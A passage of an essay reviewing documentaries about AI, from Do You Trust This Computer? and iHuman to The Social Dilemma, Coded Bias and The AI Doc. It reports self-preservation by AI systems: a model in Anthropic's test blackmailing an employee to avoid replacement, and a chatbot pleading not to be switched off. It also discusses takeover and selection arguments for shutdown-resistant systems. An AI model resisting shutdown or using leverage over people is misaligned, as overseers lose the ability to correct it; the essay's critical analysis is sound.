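Musk's best-known remark comes just before the final montage. He says the least scary future he can think of is one in which people have at least "democratized AI", because a company or small group with a godlike superintelligence could take over the world. He adds that an AI, unlike a human dictator, would never die, so it could become "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

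The remark conflates two kinds of takeover, one in which a few people use an obedient AI to rule everyone else and one in which the AI itself rules. Reporters interpreted it differently. The immortal dictator is the superintelligence's developer in Ducharme's *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018) and an evil computer in GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*. The difference matters because wider access to AI might prevent the first kind of takeover but make the second more likely, since more people could build a machine that nobody controls. Neither version involves extinction, though permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe.

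Musk also suggests that people must "either merge with AI or be left behind". In 2016 he had co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants that connect people to computers, but the company's name does not appear in the dialogue list. No one from DeepMind replies to his claim that its software had administrator-level access to Google's servers and could, after a small update, take over all of Google's systems. DeepMind had publicly described a much narrower use of the software, saving energy on cooling in Google's data centres.

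Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* found the same lack of scrutiny elsewhere. Paine filmed Rana el Kaliouby teaching schoolchildren how her company's software reads their faces, without mentioning that advertisers were to use it to sell them things. He let Gourley predict mass unemployment without asking about Gourley's own part in it. The last caption says the industry has almost no regulations, and Vice's reviewer wondered why Paine had not asked the industry's leaders about that when he interviewed them. This is the most damaging criticism of the film, because a less respectful interviewer could have asked the question without adding to the running time.

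Other critics complained mainly of overload. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) called the film lively but "breezy to a fault", and said its articulate speakers had time only for the basics. Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* found it "frustratingly scattershot". The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* disliked the bleeping sounds and unsubtle graphics, and suspected that Paine kept returning to dystopian drama to avoid specifics. CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2018) was more sympathetic and saw the spending on the soundtrack as a way to reach the broadest possible audience.

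The film premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018 and opened at a cinema in Santa Monica. Musk then paid for anyone in the world to stream it free until Sunday night, telling his Twitter followers that nothing would affect humanity's future more than digital superintelligence. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, he said it was important that a lot of people see it. A New York cinema run didn't follow until August. The free weekend let curious people watch without buying a ticket, but it also meant that one of the film's main interviewees was paying for its publicity. His tweet presented it as a film about superintelligence, although most of it is about other subjects.

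### What Sutskever said in *iHuman*

Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman*, a 99-minute Norwegian film, premiered at the Amsterdam documentary festival in November 2019. Schei had spent nearly five years among AI developers. Most of the film is about people using AI against other people, through political advertising, predictive policing, military drones and China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. Between these chapters, Schei returns to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who are both trying to build artificial general intelligence.

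Sutskever gives a fuller version of the extinction argument than anyone in Paine's film. The transcript accompanying Piroddi's essay in *iHuman (2019)* lets a reader put his scattered remarks together:

1. The first such systems will be huge data centres, far more capable than people, and later ones will be autonomous beings with goals of their own.
2. Developers must programme their "beliefs and desires" correctly, or natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first.
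3. Those systems need not hate us. People love animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway.
4. Teams racing one another will have less time to make sure that their systems care about humans, so several countries should build the technology together.

The second step relies on selection, which can work even if no machine reasons about survival. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, concerns what a single agent has reason to do. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 AI systems accept being switched off and 10 have a quirk that prevents it. If operators try to retire half the systems every year, after ten years about one of the obedient systems is left, along with all 10 of the others. The result would be different if engineers kept copying the obedient systems and found and removed the rest, much as breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves. Sutskever's step therefore depends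 on people losing control over which systems survive, and he doesn't explain on camera how that would happen.

He also thinks it "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the entire surface of the Earth. He says the future will be good for the AIs regardless, and "it would be nice if it would be good for humans as well". These mild words are more unsettling than Paine's music, particularly because he was building the technology.

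The Guardian's *Ilya*, a short film made from Schei's interviews and released on 2 November 2023, brought these remarks to a second audience. It places the old footage among news reports about ChatGPT and that year's call for a pause. The description credits *iHuman*, but a viewer who did not read it could easily think that Sutskever was talking about ChatGPT, which was released three years after he was filmed. Fifteen days after the short came out, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman, giving people a new reason to look for clues to what Sutskever believed. The short had about 221,000 views within three weeks, and a later copy of its YouTube page shows 650,823.

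Schmidhuber is untroubled by the prospect of machines outgrowing humanity. He calls himself a stepping stone towards greater complexity in the universe, and says he feels no more responsible for what AI will do than Einstein's parents were for what their son did. But Einstein's parents did not design his mind the way Schmidhuber has spent his career designing artificial ones. He also says that regulation cannot work, because curious scientists and rival armies will ignore it.

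Tonje Hessen Schei, who directed *iHuman* (2019), told Business Doc Europe that she did not consider such people delusional and expected AI to match or surpass us very soon. She complained more strongly about power, saying that most of the money in AI went into "spying, brainwashing and killing". One of her interviewees says almost exactly the same thing in the film, and neither gives a figure.

At least one figure in the film is wrong. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, tells both Paine and Schei that a single day of humanity's data, printed on paper, would make a stack reaching the sun four times over. He estimates 500 megabytes per person. For seven billion people, with 3,000 characters on each side of a sheet and sheets a tenth of a millimetre thick, the stack would be about 58 million kilometres high, less than halfway to the sun. Both directors used the claim without correcting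 it, though Kosinski's warning about privacy does not depend on it.

### Alarm without a request

One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) compared Schei's film to horror. The film's score is ominous, and its animated graphics show AI as a creature that might have come from the designer of *Alien*. The reviewer found the film informative but unhelpful, an hour and a half of anxiety with no call to action, but Piroddi described it as a "clarion call" for international governance. Both descriptions are fair, because speakers at the end ask for international rules and protection of human rights, but those are jobs for governments, and Schei gives viewers nothing to do about them.

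Cinemabang objected to a "parade of people painting a future" out of *The Terminator*, and thought a closing caption saying Google and Facebook refused to comment only confirmed that the film was one-sided. Schei wasn't to blame for the companies' silence, but she could have found an independent researcher to argue that superintelligence was far off, a view that Sutskever himself attributes to many experts in the field.

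*iHuman* reached fewer people in its original form than the attention to Sutskever might suggest. Cinephil, its sales agent, quotes a *Variety* report of more than 700 people at a Sunday-morning screening in Amsterdam, a good crowd for a festival. But the film's Rotten Tomatoes page has only five critics' reviews and fewer than 50 ratings from the public. The film could also reach people in other ways. ROCO Films offers a 60-minute version, which cuts more than a third of the original. In NDLA's *iHuman*, a lesson for Norwegian schools, pupils discuss in groups whether people are in control of their technology.

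The New Zealand director Leanne Pooley drew more on science fiction in *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020). Her contributors include James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, and Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut locked out by HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both are familiar to viewers who have never heard of an AI researcher. Cameron can explain with authority why audiences fear machines, but neither man's films are evidence that the fear is justified. Also in 2020, *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma* covered harms that had already happened, so their directors could film people who had suffered them.

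## Documentaries about algorithmic harm

Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* and Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* both premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2020, and both directors could demonstrate problems on camera. In Orlowski's film, the fifteen-year-old son of an addiction specialist guesses that he spends about an hour and a half a day on his phone, but the phone's record shows two hours and fifty minutes. Viewers could do the same check on their own phones. In Kantayya's film, a computer fails to detect a woman's face. Both directors could also name the companies they blamed, and those companies could respond.

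### Former insiders and an acted family

Most of Orlowski's speakers used to work for the companies they criticise. They include Tim Kendall, who worked out how Facebook would make money, Justin Rosenstein, who co-invented its like button, and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), they describe roughly the following process:

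1. A company records what each person looks at, and for how long.
2. Its software uses the record to predict which post or notification will keep that person on the app.
3. Engineers test small changes on groups of users and keep the ones that increase use.
4. More use brings in more advertising money, and more data for the next prediction.

Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, gives the example of an e-mail saying that a friend has tagged you in a photo. The e-mail could include the photo, but then you would have no reason to open the app. The insiders are good witnesses to design decisions like this one, but they have less authority on teenage depression or the future of democracy, which they also discuss.

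Between interviews, actors play a family whose teenage son, Ben, tries to give up his phone for a week. Vincent Kartheiser plays three versions of the software behind Ben's feed. They get him to pick up his phone again with a notification about his former girlfriend's new relationship, then keep him watching videos from a fictional political movement. Riot police detain Ben at one of the movement's rallies.

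The most serious objection to these scenes came from Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University. In *'The Social Dilemma' Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, she pointed out that the interviewees say software can do terrible damage without ill intent, while the drama shows three men plotting. One of the three asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben. Real ranking software makes no such assessment, which is closer to what worried the interviewees. In *The Guardian*, John Naughton defended the drama, arguing that people absorbed in their phones are hard to reach with an explanation. But Orlowski already had a good illustration of the process in Kendall's memory of Facebook staff talking about giving Mark Zuckerberg a dial to turn when he wanted more users in Korea.

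### From the feed to the end of civilisation

Tristan Harris says in the film that people watched for the moment when machines would overtake human strengths, and missed the earlier moment when technology overwhelmed human weaknesses. He calls this "checkmate on humanity". Raicu noted that Harris later told an interviewer the line had followed a part of his presentation about deepfakes that Orlowski left out.

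Near the end, Harris asks how a person watching one more video could be an existential threat. He answers that technology brings out the worst in society, and that the worst in society is the threat. Kendall says that in the short term he worries most about civil war. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, thinks another twenty years on the same course would probably ruin democracies and the world economy and leave climate change unsolved, and that people would probably not survive.

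As in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the feed is an example of a machine with a badly chosen goal but not of one that resists correction, so people themselves would have to cause the destruction. Lanier's conclusion requires that feeds divide people, that this division prevents governments from dealing with some great danger, and that the danger then kills everyone. The film gives some evidence for the first claim and much less for the second, and it doesn't explain why the danger would kill everyone. Harris made a narrower claim about "a kind of existential threat to democracy and a functioning society" in an interview quoted by AIER, an American economic research institute. A democracy can collapse without its citizens dying, so a viewer who hears "existential" used in both senses could mistake a political warning for a prediction of extinction.

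### How many households watched

Netflix released the film on 9 September 2020. In a letter to shareholders, Netflix (2020) reported that 38 million households had watched it in its first 28 days, making it the service's second most-watched documentary feature. *American Murder*, in first place, was projected to reach 52 million.

When Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* came out, Netflix counted a household as having watched a film once somebody had played two minutes of it, according to FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows*. Until the previous December, Netflix had required 70 per cent of a film, or about 66 minutes of Orlowski's 94. The 38 million households counted in the first month therefore include an unknown number that gave up early. According to a podcast introduction in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), the film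 reached over 100 million people. The first month's households would need to average 2.6 viewers each to account for that figure, though others will have watched later.

The film won two Emmys from seven nominations, for its writing and its picture editing.

### Facebook's reply and the scholars' objections

Orlowski said in an interview reported in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’* that the biggest apps "were designed to get us to come back". Facebook denied in a seven-point rebuttal, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), that its News Feed teams had any incentive to increase the time people spent. It cited a 2018 change that favoured "meaningful social interactions" over viral videos and reduced use by 50 million hours a day. That was roughly two minutes for each of its approximately 1.4 billion daily users at the time. But in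 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, from documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the same change rewarded angry posts.

Other parts of the reply do not address the film's claims. Facebook said it does not sell people's information, but Aza Raskin, one of the film's main critics of the company, says the same thing on camera. His complaint is that companies use the data to predict and influence behaviour. Facebook also said that, of the hate speech it removed in one quarter, it had found over 94 per cent before anyone reported it. That figure does not measure how much hate speech stayed up. The company's objections were stronger when it complained that Orlowski had interviewed no current employees and noted that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide who should see his film.

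Facebook did not address the film's most alarming figures. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt says in the film that hospital admissions for self-harm rose by 189 per cent among preteen American girls, and suicides by 151 per cent, and that the timing points to social media. The timing alone does not show that social media caused the increases. The psychologist Candice Odgers has since written that researchers looking for the large effects Haidt describes have mostly found small, mixed or no associations.

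Harris overstates the software's power when he cites an MIT study in which false stories on Twitter spread six times faster than true ones. The study attributed this mainly to people choosing to share them, and most of its data came from before 2016, when Twitter began using software to rank its main feed. Part of what the film blames on algorithms therefore comes from people's taste for surprising news.

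In The Social Dilemma, Orlowski shows protesters in Hong Kong pulling down a lamp post while Harris talks about rumours and attacks on mobile-phone towers. The protesters were opposing surveillance, but other people had later passed the clip off as an attack on a 5G tower. The makers say on the film's website that they chose the clip deliberately as an example of misinformation, but a viewer who did not recognise it could easily believe the false version.

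Critics disagreed about who was missing from the cast. An article for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank that favours free markets, objected that all but one of the commentators criticise social media. Pranav Malhotra complained in *Slate* that Orlowski had overlooked people who had been criticising social media for years, such as the scholars Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan. Malhotra's complaint is more damaging, because the film credits repentant engineers with discovering problems that had already been studied by outsiders who had never profited from social media.

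### The white mask and *Gender Shades*

Noble speaks in *Coded Bias*, as does Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who also appears in Orlowski's film. Kantayya has said that a few years earlier she did not know what an algorithm was, and that O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* drew her to the subject. The film's central figure is Joy Buolamwini, who as a graduate student at MIT was building a mirror that would lay digital images over the viewer's face. The software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

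The scene is short and easy to understand, but it shows only one program failing one person. To find out whether the problem was general, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face software, as they report in *Gender Shades*. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of the first collection and 86.2 per cent of the second. A program could therefore have scored nearly 80 per cent on the first collection by being right about every lighter-skinned face and wrong about all the others.

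They then built a fairer test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the faces by sex and by a scale of skin types that dermatologists use. Three companies' programs had to classify each face as a man's or a woman's.

| Company | Errors, all faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
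| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was closer to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin than to its error rate for lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate hid this difference. Buolamwini and Gebru also examined gender and skin colour in combination as well as separately. This mattered because Face++ made hardly any mistakes with darker-skinned men.

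*Gender Shades* tested a different task from the one police cameras perform. The mirror had to detect a face, the programs in *Gender Shades* had to guess a person's sex, and a police camera has to check whether a passer-by is a particular wanted person. Poor results on one task are a good reason to test the others, but they do not establish the error rate for a police camera.

### London streets and a Brooklyn lobby

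Kantayya filmed Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch as she monitored police trials of live face recognition in London. In the film, officers stop a 14-year-old black schoolboy after a false match. Two University of Essex researchers observed the last six trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct.

Even a fairly accurate facial recognition system can produce mostly false alarms when hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the system recognises eight. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it also produces about 50 false alarms, so about 50 of its 58 alerts are mistakes.

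The landlord of the Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn wanted to replace tenants' key fobs with face recognition. The tenants, most of them black, organised against the plan, and the landlord dropped it in 2019. Some objected more to being watched in their own homes than to the technology's errors. A *New York Times* review highlighted the film's argument that even a perfect system would threaten people's liberty. Making the software more accurate would therefore address the concern about errors while making the concern about surveillance more pressing.

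### Face recognition since the film

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first study had not tested, was wrong about 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that naming the companies publicly had helped, though the researchers could not rule out that the three would have improved anyway.

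Identification also became much more accurate overall, but gaps between groups remained. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many programs confused two Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times more often than two white people. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police used to search their database of photographs. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people and 5.5 per cent of searches for black people.

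Kantayya's film includes Buolamwini's testimony to Congress in May 2019 and San Francisco's ban that month on face recognition by city agencies. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general face-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. The film did not open in cinemas, where it took $10,236, until that November, and it reached Netflix only in April 2021. It is therefore better evidence of how a campaign succeeded than of what a documentary can do, although it will have brought the campaign to many more people.

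Laws changed less than company policies did. Members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using face recognition, but it did not pass. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal in Britain ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, but police forces rewrote their policies and kept using it. The European Union went further, and since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

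### Who should fix it

Kantayya blames particular companies, police forces and landlords, and the speakers in her film want tests, bans and new laws. Outsiders can later check whether such remedies worked, as Raji and Buolamwini did when they retested the programs.

Orlowski's framing is closer to that of the extinction films. A former Apple and Google executive says near the start that there is "no one bad guy". Most of the other speakers blame a business model that pushes every company towards the same behaviour, much as Ilya Sutskever blamed the race between AI developers in *iHuman*. Harris says the platforms should be responsible for the damage, and other speakers ask for regulation. In a review of *The Social Dilemma* for RogerEbert.com, Minow also mentions a tax on the data companies hold.

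Unlike Schei, Orlowski tells viewers what they can do. As the credits roll, his interviewees recommend turning off notifications, ignoring recommended videos and setting rules for children's phones. Elizabeth Pankova objected in *The New Republic* that this leaves users to solve a problem the companies made. Raicu replied that the speakers offer the tips as self-defence until regulators act. Minow ended her review by saying she was going to delete Twitter from her phone. No comparable step would protect a person from a superintelligence, because someone who never uses AI would be in as much danger as everyone else.

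## The AI Doc and the rival films of 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a 104-minute documentary about extinction, algorithmic harm and the hoped-for benefits of AI. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher appears on screen as an anxious father-to-be and questions more than 40 people, including the heads of three leading AI companies. Valerie Veatch, Nick Holt and Adam Bhala Lough also had AI documentaries at American cinemas or festivals in 2026, and each relied on a different kind of source.

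### How the film came about

The idea for *The AI Doc* came from its producers, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who won Oscars in March 2023 for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The next week, "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch to say AI was coming fast, Kwan recalls in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*. The producers have also said that Tristan Harris approached them and that they chose the subject after watching *The A.I. Dilemma*, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*.

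Kwan and Wang recruited the team behind *Navalny*. Silverstein reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Roher told the premiere audience he had refused at first. In the film, he instead tells OpenAI's Sam Altman that the project began when an image generator impressed and terrified him. That may be how his own interest began, but it leaves out the campaigner who helped start the project and then became one of its main speakers.

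Ted Tremper, another producer, sent more than 80 e-mails to people in the AI industry and got six replies, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026), an Associated Press report. Those six helped him reach others. The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and filmed more than 40, producing some 3,300 pages of transcripts. If each page holds a minute of talk, the transcripts cover 55 hours, and the film could use about 3 per cent of that. Even if the film had no animation or home scenes, each speaker would have had less than 2.6 minutes on average.

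The producers of *The AI Doc* had hoped to finish in a year but took almost three. Producer Diane Becker said the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". They therefore concentrated on the economic, political and ideological pressures that make companies hurry, which change more slowly than the products do. One audience reviewer on Rotten Tomatoes criticized the result as "surprisingly incurious about how AI actually works".

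### Is this a good time to have a child?

Roher suggested the father-to-be story on a video call, and told TheWrap it was "an ADHD impulse". His wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, was expecting their first child. Tyrell was also about to become a father, and the two babies were born a week apart. Tyrell told POV Magazine that he'd had all the same panic attacks as Roher but was glad to have had them off camera (*How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*).

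The pregnancy gives Roher a question he can ask anyone and viewers can imagine asking for themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky advises against having more children. Another speaker calls this the best time in history to have one. Altman says he isn't scared, because "I'm expecting in March". The premiere audience responded to that line with something between a laugh and a gasp.

The answers are poor evidence about extinction, though, because people may or may not want a child whether they put the risk at zero or at 10 per cent. Altman's remark shows he is willing to be a parent in a world with AI, which is compatible with almost any view of the argument.

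### Four rounds of interviews

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the people Roher interviewed, describes the film's structure with her co-author in Muldowney and Bender (2026), *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*:

1. Roher talks to the pessimists, who convince him that people are heading for misery or extinction.
2. His wife says she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to the optimists.
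3. He looks for people who can guide him between the two.
4. He concludes that the company heads hold all the power, and goes to see them.

Many of the clips in the third round come from interviews that viewers have already seen, so the editing partly creates the shift from despair to hope. The order also suggests that the truth lies between Yudkowsky and Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who expects AI to solve humanity's great problems. Bender, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji do not fit neatly between the two, because they think both extremes distract from the harm that companies are doing now.

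On extinction, one speaker says that a superintelligence might treat people as we treat ants when we build a freeway, a comparison Sam Harris and Elon Musk had already made. The film also cites a more recent test by Anthropic, in which a model facing replacement blackmailed an employee over an affair. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that. "No, it learned to do that on its own," replies Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

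Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, objects that Anthropic's staff tried hundreds of prompts to produce this result. Her objection is compatible with Ladish's answer. Nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but the researchers set up a situation in which blackmail was likely. The test shows that such a model can choose blackmail under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

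Journalists were already repeating the story without telling readers that the victim was fictional. Silverstein wrote that an AI had learned to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced", and the Associated Press mentioned AI "blackmailing its programmers".

### What the company heads gave away

Roher interviewed Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He described a "full-court press" in which the team asked everyone they knew how to reach each man, down to the babysitter of his children. Mark Zuckerberg declined. Musk accepted but, by most accounts, was then too busy to come.

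In the interviews, viewers hear directly from people building AI that they cannot promise it will be safe. When Roher asks Altman to reassure him that everything will be fine, Altman answers "That is impossible", according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*. Altman also says it unsettles him a little that today's children will never be smarter than AI. Amodei says that "this train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will get squished, as Liedtke (2026) reports in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*.

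But Amodei is also helping to drive the race. His remark raises the question of what Anthropic would do if its rivals agreed to slow down, and calling the race unstoppable gives a company head a convenient reason to stay in it. Muldowney and Bender cite a *Variety* report that the publicity teams at all three companies were impressed with Roher's project, and take it as a sign that the film lacks credibility. This is weak evidence on its own, since publicists can admire a fair interviewer. Still, Roher himself complained afterwards, in remarks quoted by The News International's *Can AI be trusted?*, that one executive was "media-trained up the wazoo", and an interviewer who expects rehearsed answers needs evidence to challenge them.

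### Release and reviews

The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March, where it took about $1.3 million. Viewers could stream it from 14 April.

In June, 89 per cent of the 53 reviews of *The AI Doc* on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, as were 87 per cent of the public's ratings. By October, the critics' figure was 86 per cent of 57 reviews. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave the film 65 out of 100 from ten reviews. The two sites' results are compatible because most critics recommended the film, many of them with reservations. If ten critics all gave a film six out of ten and recommended it, it would score 100 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes and 60 on Metacritic.

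Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, praised Roher for starting a conversation instead of drawing conclusions, but wished he had asked who could afford the digital tutors and doctors the optimists promised. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the optimists naive and the pessimists more realistic, since most of the disasters the pessimists described involved companies putting profit before safety. Such disasters are a reason to distrust companies but do not show that a superintelligence would have goals of its own, so even a reviewer impressed by the pessimists may have come away with a different argument from Yudkowsky's.

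According to LiFO's Greek news report *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*, the *New York Times* critic was less enthusiastic, finding the film often interesting but more confusing than clarifying. The critic thought the meetings with the company heads were the best part.

### Two opposite complaints about balance

Bender says she agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to help his audience make sense of the talk about AI. She and Muldowney call the film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" (boosters expect AI to bring great benefits). They say Roher repeats both camps' claims without checking them, and treats very different products, and machines nobody has built, as a single thing called AI.

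They give two examples. One speaker says that AI can make pictures and video "from scratch", which omits the enormous number of other people's images the software learned from. Another says that because a language model can find patterns in language, AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. The second claim does need a challenge, because a model can learn from text only where people have written a great deal of it, and most of the universe has no comparable stock of data. A director with no technical training could have asked where the data would come from.

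Muldowney and Bender are less persuasive when they dismiss the pessimists as "unhinged" and their machines as imaginary, because they do not say which step of the extinction argument fails.

Weiss-Blatt accuses Roher of false balance for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, and that he gives undeserved authority to people who spread panic. AI Impacts' surveys don't support her premise, since about half of the researchers who answered the extinction questions in the latest put the risk at 10 per cent or more. She also introduces Yudkowsky as a writer of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which is true but omits his two decades of work on alignment.

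Weiss-Blatt's fact-checking is more useful. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, tells Roher that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer, privacy, employment and competition law all apply to AI already. But Leahy was talking about development, and most of those laws govern what a company does with a product. None of them requires a company to get permission before training a powerful model. Still, his claim was too sweeping by the time the film opened, because California already required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

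Weiss-Blatt also objects to journalist Karen Hao's warning that data centres could leave people without drinking water. She notes that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a county-wide figure cannot rule out a shortage in one town with a small supply.

Weiss-Blatt wanted viewers to know that Leahy has called for a 20-year pause and that Yudkowsky would have governments bomb rogue data centres. She also reports that Harris, whom the film presents as between the camps, runs a centre that received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included coordinating messages about existential risk. Captions could have shown all of this in a few seconds. By the same standard, the film should also have included captions on what the optimists and the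 company heads stood to earn.

The film-makers have defended their approach in interviews. Roher told Engadget, in *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, that he saw the film as a sort of "first date" with AI. Tremper said the film assumed "zero knowledge", and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. Kwan wanted critics and company heads in the same film so that viewers could see where they agreed. These are good reasons for a simple film with a wide range of speakers, but newcomers are the viewers least able to spot a false claim. Wang called Roher a "great BS meter" because he would stop people and ask exactly what they meant, but that question makes a claim clearer without testing whether it is true.

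### Veatch's history of an idea

Bender much preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, the other Sundance documentary in which she appears. Its director, Valerie Veatch, had joined a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She was horrified by Sora's racist and sexist output and by OpenAI's lack of interest in the problem. She followed up the footnotes in her reading and interviewed three dozen experts from many fields.

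Veatch's 110-minute film traces AI back past the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave it its name, to the beginnings of modern statistics. Machine learning is largely applied statistics, and several founders of statistics were eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation. Veatch connects this history to the present-day harms of AI, including environmental damage and the mistreatment of the workers behind the products.

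A method can be sound even if its origin was bad, and doctors use correlation to find out what causes cancer regardless of what Galton wanted it for. The history is more relevant to the habit of ranking minds on one scale. Galton pursued this ranking, and Bostrom relied on it when he placed the village idiot and Edward Witten close together on a line that continues to superintelligence. If intelligence is many separate abilities, "smarter than people" is vaguer than it sounds. But a machine could still be dangerous if it were better than people at the abilities that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion.

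One headline called *Ghost in the Machine* "already behind the times", and Muldowney and Bender replied that history stays relevant when companies change their marketing. They are right about the history, but it doesn't show how capable the next systems will be. Of 18 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, 78 per cent were positive. Seattle's festival also selected the film (Thornwood, 2026, *Emily M. Bender featured in the new documentary Ghost in the Machine*). It later streamed on the YouTube channel of PBS, the American public broadcaster. The Sundance Institute brought Veatch together with Roher, Tyrell and Kwan for a discussion, *Beyond the Hype*.

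### Converts and a talking copy of Altman

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on 6 June 2026. Holt chose scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who had dramatically changed their minds about AI. The film opens with Geoffrey Hinton, 78, who spends his days in nature and says his main mission is now to warn people. Weitzman (2026), who reviewed the film for TheWrap, thought its scariest subject might be the people who made AI rather than the technology.

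Converts are often more convincing than lifelong believers because they have something to lose by saying that their own work may be dangerous. But a film about people who changed their minds cannot show how many of their colleagues looked at the same evidence without changing theirs.

Adam Bhala Lough made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* after months of unanswered requests to interview Altman. He had an engineer in India build a chatbot that looked and talked like Altman, and made this "Sam Bot" the film's main character. Lawyers warned Lough about the risk, but he felt safe because OpenAI had released a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson's after she refused to lend hers.

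When Lough considers switching the bot off for good, it tries to talk him out of it, saying it wants to survive "for the sake of the greater good". This is close to a filmed example of instrumental convergence, the step that Paine left out of *Do You Trust This Computer?* But a language model might also produce such a plea after training on stories in which robots beg for their lives, and Lough's bot had no means of resisting. He decided to give it to Altman and does not know what happened to it.

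### From the closing credits to Netflix

"Apocaloptimist" is Roher's answer to the film's central question. He told the Associated Press that he expects salvation and apocalypse "both at the same time", and hopes people can walk a "narrow path" between them, a phrase Harris had used in his 2025 TED talk. Expecting both is reasonable for a technology that may cure diseases and destroy jobs, but it makes no sense if the apocalypse is extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the cures.

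Kwan says the film "doesn't tell you what to do", but experts at the end suggest five kinds of action, according to Reality TV World, and a code on the screen takes viewers to a campaign website. Harris's centre offers a discussion guide, a policy report and membership of a "Human Movement" on its page *The AI Doc*. It also lists seven principles:

- safety testing before release, and openness about it
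- a legal duty of care towards the public
- products that do not pretend to be human
- protection for meaningful work
- protection for rights and personal data
- limits agreed between countries
- a wider spread of power over AI

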